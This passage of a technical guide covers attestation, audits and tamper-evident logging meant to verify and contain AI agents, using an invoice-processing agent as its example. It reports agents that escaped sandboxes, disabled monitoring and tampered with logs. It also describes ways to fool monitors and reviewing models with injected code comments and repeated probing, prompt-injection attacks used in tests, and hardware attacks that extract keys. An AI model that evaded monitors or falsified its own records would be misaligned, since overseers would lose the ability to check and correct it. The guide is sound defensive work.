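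The firm can also wait a few weeks before adopting a release, in case others find problems first. Waiting takes almost no effort, but it depends on other people examining the release, and it leaves known flaws unpatched in the meantime. One developer interviewed by Wilde and colleagues described how this risk grows after an urgent fix: the team has to publish the source quickly so that others can reproduce the build, and attackers can use that source to find the flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

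The invoice firm should probably review the differences by default, with a separate rule for urgent security fixes. It can stop the agent for a day while a reviewer reads the fix, because the invoices can be processed a day later. A hospital that relies on its agent for patient care may have to accept the fix first and review it afterwards. In both cases, the contract should require the provider to deliver the source and the build recipe before the new build goes live.

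## Checking a system whose code or model must stay secret

A reviewer needs the source code to read and rebuild the software, but a provider may refuse to supply it. An agent's prompts and code are often what the provider sells, and a commercial model's weights are worth even more. Without the source, the invoice firm can still check a measurement, but it learns only whether today's build is the same as yesterday's, not what either build does.

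How much secrecy matters depends on the claim. C2 to C5, which cover the network, the files, the password and the record, rest mainly on the policy enforcer, which a provider can publish while keeping the agent secret. Secrecy is a bigger problem for C1, which requires a review of the whole build. The firm may also want to know which model is directing the agent, and it can't learn that from the enforcer's code.

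### Publishing the guardrail and keeping the agent secret

A guardrail is a check that inspects an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls and blocks those that break a rule. A developer can advertise one and then skip it, and a user of the online service can't tell. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, offer a way to prove that the guardrail ran without revealing the agent:

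1. A TEE loads and measures an open-source wrapper program, which contains the guardrail and its settings.
2. The developer loads the secret agent into the wrapper. The measurement doesn't cover the agent.
3. The wrapper passes the user's message to the agent and applies the guardrail to what goes in and out, including any tool calls.
4. The wrapper hashes the message and the reply together and has the hardware put that hash in the attestation report.
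5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public source, and recomputes the hash from the message and reply.

Without the hash, a developer could pair a genuine report from a guarded session with an unguarded reply. Jin and colleagues also allow a version that hashes only the reply. A customer should prefer the full version, which also hashes the question, because the reply-only version would let the developer present a guarded reply to one question as the answer to another.

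They built the system for OpenClaw on AWS Nitro Enclaves and simulated three kinds of cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation document in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification caught every change. This is good evidence that the basic checks work, but none of these trials had an agent try to get a harmful reply past the guardrail.

Replies and guardrail checks took 25 to 38% longer with the TEE than without it. Producing a report added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much, mainly because an enclave needs a larger machine to keep its whole system in memory. The server used for comparison was very cheap, though, and the larger one costs about 19 cents an hour.

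Jin and colleagues stress that a proof of guardrail execution isn't a proof of safety, and their test results support this. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, detected only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of its "unsafe" verdicts were wrong. The guardrail is also public, so a malicious developer can keep testing the agent's replies against it until they get through. A bug in the wrapper could let the agent bypass the guardrail. To reduce that risk, Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add only prompts, not executable code, after the measurement. They also want users to insist on guardrails and wrappers that the wider community considers best practice.

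Their experiment ran both Llama Guard and the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, on outside services, which is another gap they leave to the user's judgement. The public code specifies which service the wrapper calls, and it can check the service's certificate, but the user still has to trust that service to run the model it advertises.

The prompts-only rule wouldn't suit an invoice agent that writes and runs programs. Airlock's layout fits better because the enforcer has its own confidential VM and the agent can run any code in another. The provider could have outsiders review the enforcer before it loads the secret agent in encrypted form. The firm would then have support for C2 to C5 without seeing the agent's code, but it would still have no protection from an agent that approved fraudulent invoices.

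### Running the audit inside a TEE

Some questions are about the model itself, such as how often it produces toxic text. The provider won't hand its weights to the auditor, and the auditor won't hand its tests to the provider, who could train the model to pass them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have both sides load their secrets into a TEE that neither controls. (Despite the name, this isn't the *Attestable Audit* paper on certified builds.)

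Their protocol has three stages. In each, anyone uploading something secret first checks the TEE's attestation report and then encrypts the upload with the public key in that report, as the invoice firm does.

**Preparation** is optional. The provider uploads the model, and the TEE makes a compressed copy that needs less memory. The TEE then hashes both versions and publishes an attestation that the compressed copy came from the original.

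The provider uploads the model to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the auditor uploads the test program and its data. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox so that neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the measurement. It releases one overall result and publishes an attestation in a transparency log. The attestation ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the data.

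During use, a TEE fetches the audit's attestation from the log, loads the provider's model, and stops if the model's hash doesn't match the one in the attestation. The user then sends an encrypted prompt. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the reply. The user can later show this attestation to a regulator if the audit seems to have missed something.

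The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on a Nitro enclave, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Enclaves can't use a GPU, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to 4 bits per weight and ran it on four processor cores. The accuracy figures come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
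| Same number of cores without an enclave, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues summarise the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The second figure, however, matches the ratio of CPU cost to GPU cost ($2.61 to $0.12). By the same prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. It is also about 110 times slower, so auditing a million tokens would take more than six days instead of an hour and a half.

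The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. Most of the remaining slowdown came from running without a GPU, so confidential GPUs should help a great deal. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that a production version on such GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they noted in 2025 that confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100 didn't yet support several GPUs working together. An auditor should find out what it would cost to run the model in question this way before promising anything.

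Compression also weakens the result. The attestation proves that the small model came from the large one, but the two may behave differently, and accuracy here fell by more than seven points. If the provider audits the small model but serves the large one, the audit score only approximates the large model's score.

Users see neither the tests nor the data, so they must trust that the auditor and the regulator agreed on sensible ones. They must also trust the hardware's maker. Repeating the audit on several makers' hardware lets users choose which attestation to trust, but a break in any of those TEEs could leak the weights and the tests.

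A benchmark score doesn't measure containment, but an auditor could write a test program that checks it. For the invoice firm, the program could start the provider's secret agent in a copy of the sandbox, try to reach forbidden addresses and paths from inside the sandbox, and report how many attempts succeeded.

### Letting an open model read the secret code

Even with such tests, someone has to read the code. An "auditor in a box" is an open-weight model that reads it inside a TEE and releases only a verdict. The firm and the provider can both study the model beforehand, and neither sees what the other puts into the TEE.

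They first sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the exact prompts, any small programs to run, and the form of the output. For the invoice agent, they might use one prompt to ask whether anything can change the enforcer's policy at run time without extending the measurement. The firm checks the attestation report, which must cover the reviewing model and the plan. The provider then encrypts its source code for the TEE. The model reads the code and answers, and an ordinary program releases only a yes or a no.

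That program limits each run to one bit of information, even if the model misbehaves. A thousand runs could still leak a thousand bits, so the plan should also cap the number of runs.

The box could also tie its verdict to the running software by doing an attested build of the code it has just read and signing the verdict together with the measurement.

#### Mistakes and manipulation

Llama Guard's results suggest that a reviewing model will make mistakes, and finding a flaw in a policy enforcer is probably harder than spotting an unsafe message. Suppose the model catches 90% of flawed builds and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 20 builds in 1,000 are flawed, it catches 18 and misses two. It also flags 49 sound builds, so almost three in four flags are false alarms.

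An honest provider therefore needs a way to appeal, for example by supplying missing context or proposing a second question that both sides sign. The box should log every appeal, including failed ones, because a provider with unlimited retries could keep editing the code until the flag disappeared.

Manipulation is a bigger problem because the provider wrote the text that the model reads. The provider could add a comment claiming that a security team has approved a dangerous function, or one that gives the model instructions. Because the model is public, the provider can test such tricks on it in private. If each disguised version of a flawed build had an independent 10% chance of passing, a provider who tried 50 versions would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one that passed. The model's error rate on code written in good faith is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on code written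 to deceive it.

The plan could list several reviewing models and have the TEE pick one at random after the provider submits its code, since a trick that fools one model may not fool another. Each side could also add its own secret filter that can only flag suspicious text. These measures make cheating harder, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of the remaining risk. For now, the firm could use the verdicts to decide which parts of the code a person should read under a confidentiality agreement, but it would be unwise to treat a "no" as an approval.

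A box can also examine private records, for instance to check whether the agent ever contacted an unlisted address. A short, fixed program can answer that exactly, and instructions hidden in a log can't manipulate it, so the plan should use the model only where the question needs judgement. Either way, the answer covers only the records the provider put in. The idea has a working demonstration but hasn't yet been tested against a provider with a strong reason to cheat.

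### Proving which model produced a reply

A customer who distrusts the hardware's maker needs evidence that doesn't come from a chip. One option is a proof of inference, a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. Such a proof provides what Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call computational integrity, the assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input.

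Auditors also want to know whether the model has changed. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research workshop, points out that a third party's evaluation may no longer be valid if the provider has since modified the model. Customers want to know for commercial reasons. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money.

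Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November 2026. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights. After each reply, the provider repeats the computation and produces a proof. Anyone who has the commitment, prompt, reply and proof can check them on an ordinary processor, without the weights.

#### How a short proof can cover a long computation

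The checker can't redo the model's computation, which involves billions of numbers. Proofs of this kind work because writing a list of numbers as a polynomial turns a small change in the list into a large one.

The line 2 + 3x encodes the list 2, 5, because it equals 2 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. If a cheat changes the 5 to a 6, the line becomes 2 + 4x. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 97, as in the toy hash, so x can be any number from 0 to 96. The two lines agree at x = 0 and differ at the other 96 values, so a test at one random value catches the change 96 times in 97.

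The prover turns the statement "each step follows from the last" into equations between polynomials, and the checker tests those equations at points the prover can't choose. Longer lists need polynomials of higher degree, but two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d values, so a random test hardly ever misses a difference if the number system is large enough. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper about a competing system, reports that FlashProve uses 64-bit numbers, which allow about 18 billion billion values. The proof also masks the numbers it reveals, so the checker learns nothing about the weights.

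The equations must hold exactly, but providers usually run language models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The results can change slightly with the software, the number of requests processed together and the order of additions. FlashProve therefore proves the output of an integer version of the model.

#### Speed and cost

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active per token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores handle about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment can be used for about 16 million requests.

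The GPU time was about 72 times what vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, takes to process the same text as a prompt, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Reading a prompt usually takes less GPU time per token than writing a reply, so the ratio to the total time for a long reply is probably lower.

FlashProve is still much faster than an earlier system, VerInf. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours for VerInf to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds of GPU time.

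The proof comes after the reply, and Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) notes that a tampered reply can therefore arrive before anyone detects it. FlashProve is fastest with batches of 24 requests, and a full batch takes almost four minutes. An invoice agent would have to wait that long at every step or act on each reply before checking it.

#### What a FlashProve proof leaves open

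The window of 1,024 tokens is small compared with what an agent sends the model at each step. By default, a proof checks only the token that follows the text in the window. A customer can ask for every token in the reply to be checked, and Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this made no measurable difference to speed. Solberg points out that a provider can still cut a reply short, because the shortened text passes as a shorter reply.

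A provider also can't serve replies from the ordinary floating-point model and prove them with the integer version. Ticong reports that none of 192 floating-point replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position. That fits the tests Solberg cites, in which the two versions chose different tokens at 6.8% or more of positions. At 6.8%, if the differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout about once in 1,100 tries. FlashProve offers a check that tolerates some differences, but a reply that passes may not have come from the model at all, so the customer needs to know how much difference the check allows.

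The customer also has to get the commitment, which is the model's cryptographic fingerprint, from someone other than the provider. A valid proof shows only that the reply came from the model with that fingerprint, so a provider who published the fingerprint of a cheaper model would pass every check. An auditor who had tested the intended model could vouch for its fingerprint.

Anthropic's team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The fast verifier has no formal guarantee, but it gave the same result as the slower Lean verifier on every test proof. The repository describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact. Infobae adds that the proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and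 that the time taken to generate a proof might reveal something about the weights.

#### Alternatives with other compromises

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) mainly objects to the mismatch with ordinary serving. An honest provider whose normal reply differs from the integer model's can't produce a proof, and each failure reveals a little about the hidden computation. Song's alternative leaves the serving software unchanged and checks a random sample of its steps, allowing for rounding. A provider who cheats on half the work has a (1/2)^k chance of passing k independent checks, which shrinks quickly as k grows.

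Song's default threshold is 50%, so a provider who cheats on slightly less than half may go undetected. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the computation needed for proving by about 6.6. Song reports a full proof that took 450 seconds of GPU time, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, so it's too early to rely on it.

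Solberg's system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and where it stops, and handles up to 16,384 tokens. But its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal the weights, so Sable suits an auditor of an open-weight model but not a provider that must keep its weights secret.

Hardware attestation probably takes much less computation. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference inside TEEs, publishes a commitment to a model's weights, binds it to the server, and lets the customer's software check it on every request. However, this approach again requires trusting the chip's maker.

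FlashProve proves that a particular model produced an output, but it doesn't prove containment. The proof would pass whether the agent ran in a sealed environment or on a laptop with open internet access. If the model's output instructed the agent to send the invoices to a stranger, the proof would confirm that the approved model produced that instruction. FlashProve doesn't help with C6 either, since the provider has to process the invoice text to produce both the reply and the proof. For the invoice firm, it fills a gap in C1 by showing which model produced the agent's instructions, while the enforcer limits what the agent can do.

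### What each method keeps secret and whom it leaves the customer trusting

| Method | What stays secret | What the customer can check | Whom the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | The agent's prompts and code | A known guardrail handled this message and this reply | The TEE's maker; any outside model services; the people who reviewed the wrapper and the guardrail |
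| Attestable Audits | The weights, the test program and the test data | A model with this hash got this result, and the same model wrote this reply | The TEE's maker; the auditor and regulator who agreed on the tests |
| Auditor in a box | The source code or the records | A known model gave this answer to an agreed question | The TEE's maker; the reviewing model's judgement; the provider, for the completeness of any records |
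| FlashProve | The weights | The integer version of the committed model produces the checked tokens | Whoever vouches for the commitment; the cryptography; the authors of the verifier |

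## Recording what the agent does while it runs

An attestation report checked at nine o'clock shows the invoice firm which enforcer started and with which settings. By noon the agent may have opened a hundred invoices and made several hundred requests, none of which appear in the report. The *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), which the American non-profit MITRE released for public review in July, therefore treats run-time state as a third layer of evidence, after the state of the platform and the identity of the software image. For the invoice firm, this layer is the record promised in C5, which covers every outgoing connection.

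The record of an agent's actions has to come from a component that the agent can't reach and that sees every exit listed in the policy. A log file on the agent's own machine isn't enough, because Abdollahi and colleagues note that audits after this year's sandbox escapes found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs to conceal their actions. The record must also be linked to the environment that the firm checked, since the provider could otherwise run the agent on one machine and present a clean log from another. Finally, the record must be stored where the operator can't edit it, because the operator may have the strongest motive to do so after an incident.

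### Airlock's agent ledger

A program in Airlock's enforcer VM, the agent ledger, collects four kinds of record:

- each network or file policy that the enforcer loads, with its hash
- each file request, with the verdict
- each new connection that the agent opens, with its destination
- each connection and DNS lookup that leaves the enforcer's VM.

An auditor can use the last two kinds of record to compare what the agent asked for with what actually went out. The policy records list the permitted endpoints, which the attestation token does not, and the auditor can use them to match each decision to the rules in force at the time.

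The ledger keeps only metadata. The firm would see that the agent connected to the accounting service at 10:42, but not which supplier's entries it requested. The ledger does not record incoming traffic. It records every file creation, renaming and deletion, but combines the reads and writes of an open file into one record. This saves a lot of space, since one run in the tests made 236,000 file requests.

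#### Chaining and anchoring

The ledger numbers each record and links it to the previous one by that record's SHA-256 hash. The toy hash from earlier, the remainder after division by 97, shows what this achieves. Suppose three records have the hashes 12, 45 and 30, and the chain starts at 00:

> 0012 → 12
>
> 1245 → 81
>
> 8130 → 79

If the provider deletes the middle record, the chain ends in 66 (the remainder of 1230) instead of 79. Anyone who kept the 79 will notice, but if nobody did, the provider can present the shorter log, and every link in it will be correct.

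Airlock therefore anchors the chain in Microsoft's Azure Confidential Ledger (ACL), an append-only service. By default it groups records into two-second windows and writes one entry for each window. The entry contains the root of a Merkle tree over the window's records, the latest hash in the chain, the range of record numbers, and the identities of the sandbox and the boot. It also contains the records themselves, up to ACL's limit of 8 KiB, and a count of any that didn't fit. ACL returns a signed receipt. When the agent is idle, the ledger writes a heartbeat every ten seconds so a verifier can tell an idle agent from a recorder that has stopped.

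#### Binding the record to the attested machine

ACL accepts entries only from the holder of a registered private key. This identifies the key behind an entry, but not the software that used it. To link the key to the software, the enforcer's VM starts by putting a hash of the key's certificate and a hash of an identifier for that boot into its attestation token. The token becomes the first record in the chain, and every later ACL entry carries the same boot identifier.

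If the provider runs an unapproved enforcer and copies a genuine token to the top of its log, the forged entries will either be signed with a different key from the one in the token or carry a different boot identifier. Either mismatch exposes the forgery.

A verifier who follows this chain learns that the attested software wrote the records and that nobody has changed, reordered or removed any of them since ACL accepted them. Outside services could also use the evidence. Abdollahi and colleagues give the example of a booking website that checks whether a request comes from an agent confined by an attested enforcer under a known policy. The accounting service could require the same of the invoice agent.

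#### What survives a break-in

An attacker who takes over the enforcer's VM and obtains the ledger's key can add entries to ACL but can't change existing ones. Any local records the attacker alters will no longer match their roots. If the attacker deletes the local copies, ACL still has every record that fitted into its entries, and the counts show how many others there were.

The attacker can suppress records of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and DNS lookups from the last few seconds before the break-in, because ACL had not yet received them. Every HTTPS connection opened before the break-in is on record, since each had to wait for ACL before it could open.

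Records made after the break-in at two o'clock can't be relied on as evidence, and the log may not show when the break-in happened, because a competent intruder would keep the heartbeats going. An investigator would have to date the break-in from another source, such as the accounting service's logs, to know how much of the record to believe.

#### What the ledger costs

The wait for ACL adds 259 milliseconds to each new HTTPS connection, and ACL's own response time accounts for most of that (a median of 213). Faster hardware on the agent's side would therefore help very little. A task opened 14.6 such connections on average, mostly to call the model:

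> 0.259 seconds × 14.6 ≈ 3.8 seconds per task

The measured mean rose slightly less, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds (4%), presumably because the agent's runs vary. The tasks took 85.7 seconds with the agent and OpenShell in one VM, so the second VM and the ledger together add about 11%.

Connections wait for their records because data can't be taken back once it has left the machine. File reads don't wait, because the agent needs a connection to send the contents anywhere (though it may already have one open). Making them wait would also be impractical. If each of the 236,000 file requests in the busiest run had waited 259 milliseconds in turn, the run would have taken 17 hours longer. Queuing a record instead takes about a microsecond, and all the file records together add 0.07 seconds to an average task.

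An agent would avoid most of the delay by keeping one connection to the model open instead of making a new one for each call. But the ledger records connections, not the requests inside them, so the firm would get a less detailed record.

### Witnesses for the log

Airlock's guarantee depends on ACL actually being append-only and on the verifier seeing its current state. It is reasonable to trust Microsoft with this unless Microsoft is also the operator. Anyone who runs a log and holds its signing key can discard recent entries and sign a different history.

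An outside witness can detect this. It keeps the log's last checkpoint (a signed summary of the log's state) and signs a new checkpoint only if it extends the old one. In the toy example, a witness that had accepted 79 would reject the shortened log ending in 66.

Traefik Labs, which makes gateway software, announced a product of this kind in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*, the witness receives checkpoints and proofs but no log contents, and a customer can put it under an auditor's control, even on a network without internet access. The gateway logs both approved and refused requests, and the refusals are direct evidence that a control works. These are the vendor's claims, and although Traefik Labs reports testing its credential exchange and policy checks with other companies' products, it reports no test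 of the witnesses.

A witness protects only the history it has already seen, so an operator can still drop an entry before the next checkpoint. It also can't detect false entries. Still, a witness stores little data, and the invoice firm could probably run one itself on an ordinary server.

### TRACE

If every provider records its agents' actions in a different format, an auditor needs a different tool for each. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a proposed common format. OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, introduced it in June 2026, and the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it would govern it. AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's own page, shows how the draft builds on existing standards:

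| Part of the record | Standard |
|---|---|
| The signed envelope around everything else | EAT, a token format that follows the RATS architecture |
| The agent's identity | SPIFFE |
| The origin of the build | SLSA |
| The verifier's result | EAR |
| The entry in a transparency log | SCITT |
| The tool calls | MCP and A2A, protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another |
| The model | SPDX or CycloneDX, two inventory formats |

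The record also contains the hardware platform and its measurement, the policy's hash, the enforcement mode, and a classification of the data, such as "confidential". In the page's example, a payments agent made three tool calls, and the record contains the number of calls and a hash of the transcript, but not the transcript itself.

The example also includes a hash of a Claude model's weights. A customer can't check the hash because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights, and a gateway that only sits between the agent and its tools can't measure them. Presumably the model's provider would have to supply the hash, and the customer would have to trust it.

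#### How a record comes about

TRACE's reference implementation, cMCP, is a gateway that checks each tool call against written rules inside a TEE. It adds the call and the decision to a hash chain and, by default, signs one record at the end of the session. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes several settings that affect what a valid record is worth:

- In software mode, which runs on any laptop, the record has a signature but no hardware evidence behind it.
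- In advisory mode, the gateway logs a forbidden call and then forwards it anyway.
- In silent mode, it neither blocks forbidden calls nor logs them.

On AMD's and Intel's platforms, the gateway hashes its own code, rules and settings, and puts the result in a field of the attestation report that software can fill in. A modified gateway could put the approved hash there instead, so a verifier also has to compare the hardware's own measurement with a reference value.

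Completeness is a bigger problem. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) says that a record currently covers only the gateway: which tools the agent called, the policy decision on each call, and which policy the gateway had loaded. It doesn't cover what the tool's server did with the request. As with C5, the record is complete only if the agent has no way around the gateway. AgenTrust offers a sandbox to close off other routes but labels it experimental. A firm using cMCP would therefore still need something like Airlock to support C2.

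#### Claims, tests and adoption

In OPAQUE (2026), the company's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, says that customers can prove what their models and agents "actually did". The project's own tests so far support a much narrower claim. By late July, its verifier had successfully checked a genuine AMD report from Microsoft's cloud and a genuine Intel one from Google's. Siddique acknowledges that the version for TPMs, separate security chips found in many computers, hadn't had the same test, and that anchoring records in a transparency log was still in progress. The tests covered whether the project can check hardware evidence, and they don't show that a record stays complete when an agent tries to evade it.

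The project has also toned down some of its claims. *Hardware-attested MCP runtime* (2026), cMCP's page from June, said only the signed record leaves the TEE. It also listed OPAQUE's own attestation service as an option, with a note that the code was a stub. AgenTrust now says that what the host can read depends partly on the rules for outgoing traffic, and that the tool's server is outside the TEE. The newer wording is more believable. AgenTrust still calls the software a developer preview.

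TRACE's backers include AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body in Abu Dhabi. OPAQUE calls Microsoft a founding collaborator, but TII (2026) calls it a supporter. The first announcements said that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

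The main evidence of adoption is about 135,000 downloads in ten weeks from PyPI, the public library of Python packages. Automated build systems can download the same package repeatedly, so the count is a poor measure of how many organisations use TRACE. In their announcements, OPAQUE, the Linux Foundation and TII don't name a customer that uses the records in production or an auditor who has relied on one. Siddique himself says that an open format becomes a standard only when more than one party relies on it.

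### AEGIS: comparing actions with the job

Even with a complete record, someone must judge whether the agent's actions made sense for its job. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that tries to automate part of that judgement. AEGIS is for computing clusters where many researchers share storage and an agent works with all of its user's permissions. A hidden instruction in a data file can redirect such an agent, just as a doctored invoice could redirect the firm's agent.

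Each job comes with a signed profile listing the files, network addresses, tools, running time, memory, and exchanges with other agents that it needs. The user can write the profile, choose a template, or have a language model derive one from the task description. On each machine, a program monitors six system calls through eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel. Every second, it sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier slows the job down for a minor violation, and kills the job and revokes its credentials for a critical one. It also raises an alert if one agent writes to a path and another reads from it soon afterwards.

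The tests used four attacks:

- a poisoned file in shared storage
- instructions that another user's job left in a shared temporary folder
- a compromised tool
- two agents working together to smuggle data out.

On a real server with reports every second, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds. The delay was half the reporting interval because the researchers started each attack halfway through one. Detection took 50 milliseconds with reports every 100 milliseconds, and five seconds with reports every ten seconds.

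For every attack, the median amount of data sent out before detection was 519 bytes or less, but the attacks were tiny. A one-gigabit connection can send about 60 megabytes in half a second.

Li and colleagues also replayed the four attacks in a controlled test against other defences. A filter on outgoing data, an audit of file accesses and a strict sandbox each caught two, and a tool that analysed each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but removing any one of its four specialised checks let exactly one attack through. This suggests that the checks closely match these attacks, so a fifth kind of attack might get through. One of the checks, a search for known injection patterns, is off by default.

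In a test for false alarms, AEGIS raised no alerts on six legitimate workflows with 42 actions in total. If those actions were a random sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 7%, which would be far too high for an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. In worst-case tests of the monitoring, opening files took 24% longer and reading them took 28% longer.

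AEGIS has to trust the kernel and the monitoring program on the agent's machine. It wouldn't be enough on its own under the invoice firm's assumptions, because an agent that had taken over its kernel could send false evidence to the verifier. A builder could instead run the comparison in Airlock's enforcer, using the ledger's records of files and connections. The enforcer can't monitor which programs the agent starts inside its own VM, so that part of the profile would go unchecked.

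The profile also limits what AEGIS can catch. A cap on outgoing data might stop an agent from copying all the firm's invoices to the accounting service. But an agent that marks one fraudulent invoice as matched could go undetected, because it uses the right files, the right address and a normal amount of data.

### Keeping the record confidential

To find out why the agent matched that invoice, an investigator would want much more than Airlock's metadata. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a signed format that includes messages, tool calls and the model's reasoning traces, and fits into SCITT logs. Such a record would contain the invoices themselves, so sending it to an outside ledger in readable form would undermine C6. The provider might also object, because prompts and reasoning traces reveal how its agent works.

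Metadata can also reveal secrets. Airlock's entries in ACL include the records themselves, and a reader can learn a lot about a company from a file name such as "insolvency-advice-march.pdf". Neutral file names would help. cMCP's transcript entries contain only the tool's name, the class of data and the decision.

Traefik Labs' approach keeps more detail without publishing it. The transparency log receives only cryptographic hashes, while the full logs stay in storage that the customer controls. When a question comes up, the customer can show an auditor the relevant record, and the auditor can recompute its hash and check that it is in the transparency log.

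However, a plain hash doesn't hide a predictable value. A six-digit invoice number has only a million possibilities, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly to see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this, provided the random number is stored with the record and not in the log.

The fingerprint also can't restore a deleted record. If the provider stores the full records, it can discard any that reflect badly on it, and the log will prove only that they existed. The invoice firm should therefore have the enforcer encrypt each full record with the firm's own key and send the firm a copy as the agent works. If privacy law later requires the firm to erase a supplier's personal details, the firm can delete the record and its random number, and the fingerprint left in the log will reveal nothing about those details.

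## What a valid attestation proves and what it does not

Taken alone, a valid attestation report proves only that someone with a key certified by the chip's manufacturer signed these measurements after the verifier chose its nonce. To conclude from this that the invoice agent is contained, the firm needs seven more premises:

| Premise | What supports it | How it can fail | How a failure would show |
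|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The signing key is still inside genuine hardware. | The manufacturer's certificate and revocation list | Someone extracts the key, or the secret behind it | Often it wouldn't; the chip's identity might be missing from the operator's register |
| 2. The measured build is the reviewed one. | A rebuild, or an attested build | The provider supplies its own reference value, or an old one stays on the list | An independent rebuild gives a different measurement |
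| 3. The reviewed code is correct. | Review, tests, attempts to break it | A bug that nobody has found | Another party's logs contradict the enforcer's record |
| 4. The policy states what the firm meant. | Tests with requests that the enforcer should refuse | A rule allows more than its author realised | The record lists permitted requests that nobody expected |
| 5. No exit bypasses the enforcer. | An attested list of the environment's channels | A second network port, or signals through shared hardware | Traffic appears outside but not in the record; hardware signals may leave no sign |
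| 6. Nothing vital has changed since launch. | Run-time registers, settings that nobody can alter | A break-in, an unmeasured policy change, an old disk put back | A new report may differ, but not after a break-in |
| 7. Permitted destinations don't pass things on. | An account with few rights, unneeded features switched off | The service emails, publishes or relays what the agent sends | Only the destination's own logs would show it |

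The attestation report provides evidence about the build, the starting state and, on some platforms, the channels, but not about whether the code is correct, whether the policy is sensible or how the accounting service behaves.

All seven premises have to hold. If the firm were 95% sure of each, and they were independent, it could be only about 70% sure that the agent was contained (0.95^7 ≈ 0.70). A stronger signature scheme would hardly change that figure. Most customers would probably gain more from reviewing the enforcer more carefully or rechecking the policy.

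### A stolen signing key

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer on a server's memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers built Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, puts the cost of its equipment at under 50 euros. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that WireTap needs less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. In a poster on their attack, TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) also give a figure under $1,000, and note that earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000.

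According to Intel, Battering RAM and WireTap affect its third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4 memory. TEE.fail affects later Xeons, which use DDR5. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) described how to attack an AMD processor without a device.

| Attack | Platforms affected | Special equipment | Access needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | The attacker gets into protected memory |
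| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Physical access to the server | The attacker obtains attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system's kernel | On Intel, the attacker obtains attestation keys; on AMD, keys from a program in a confidential VM |
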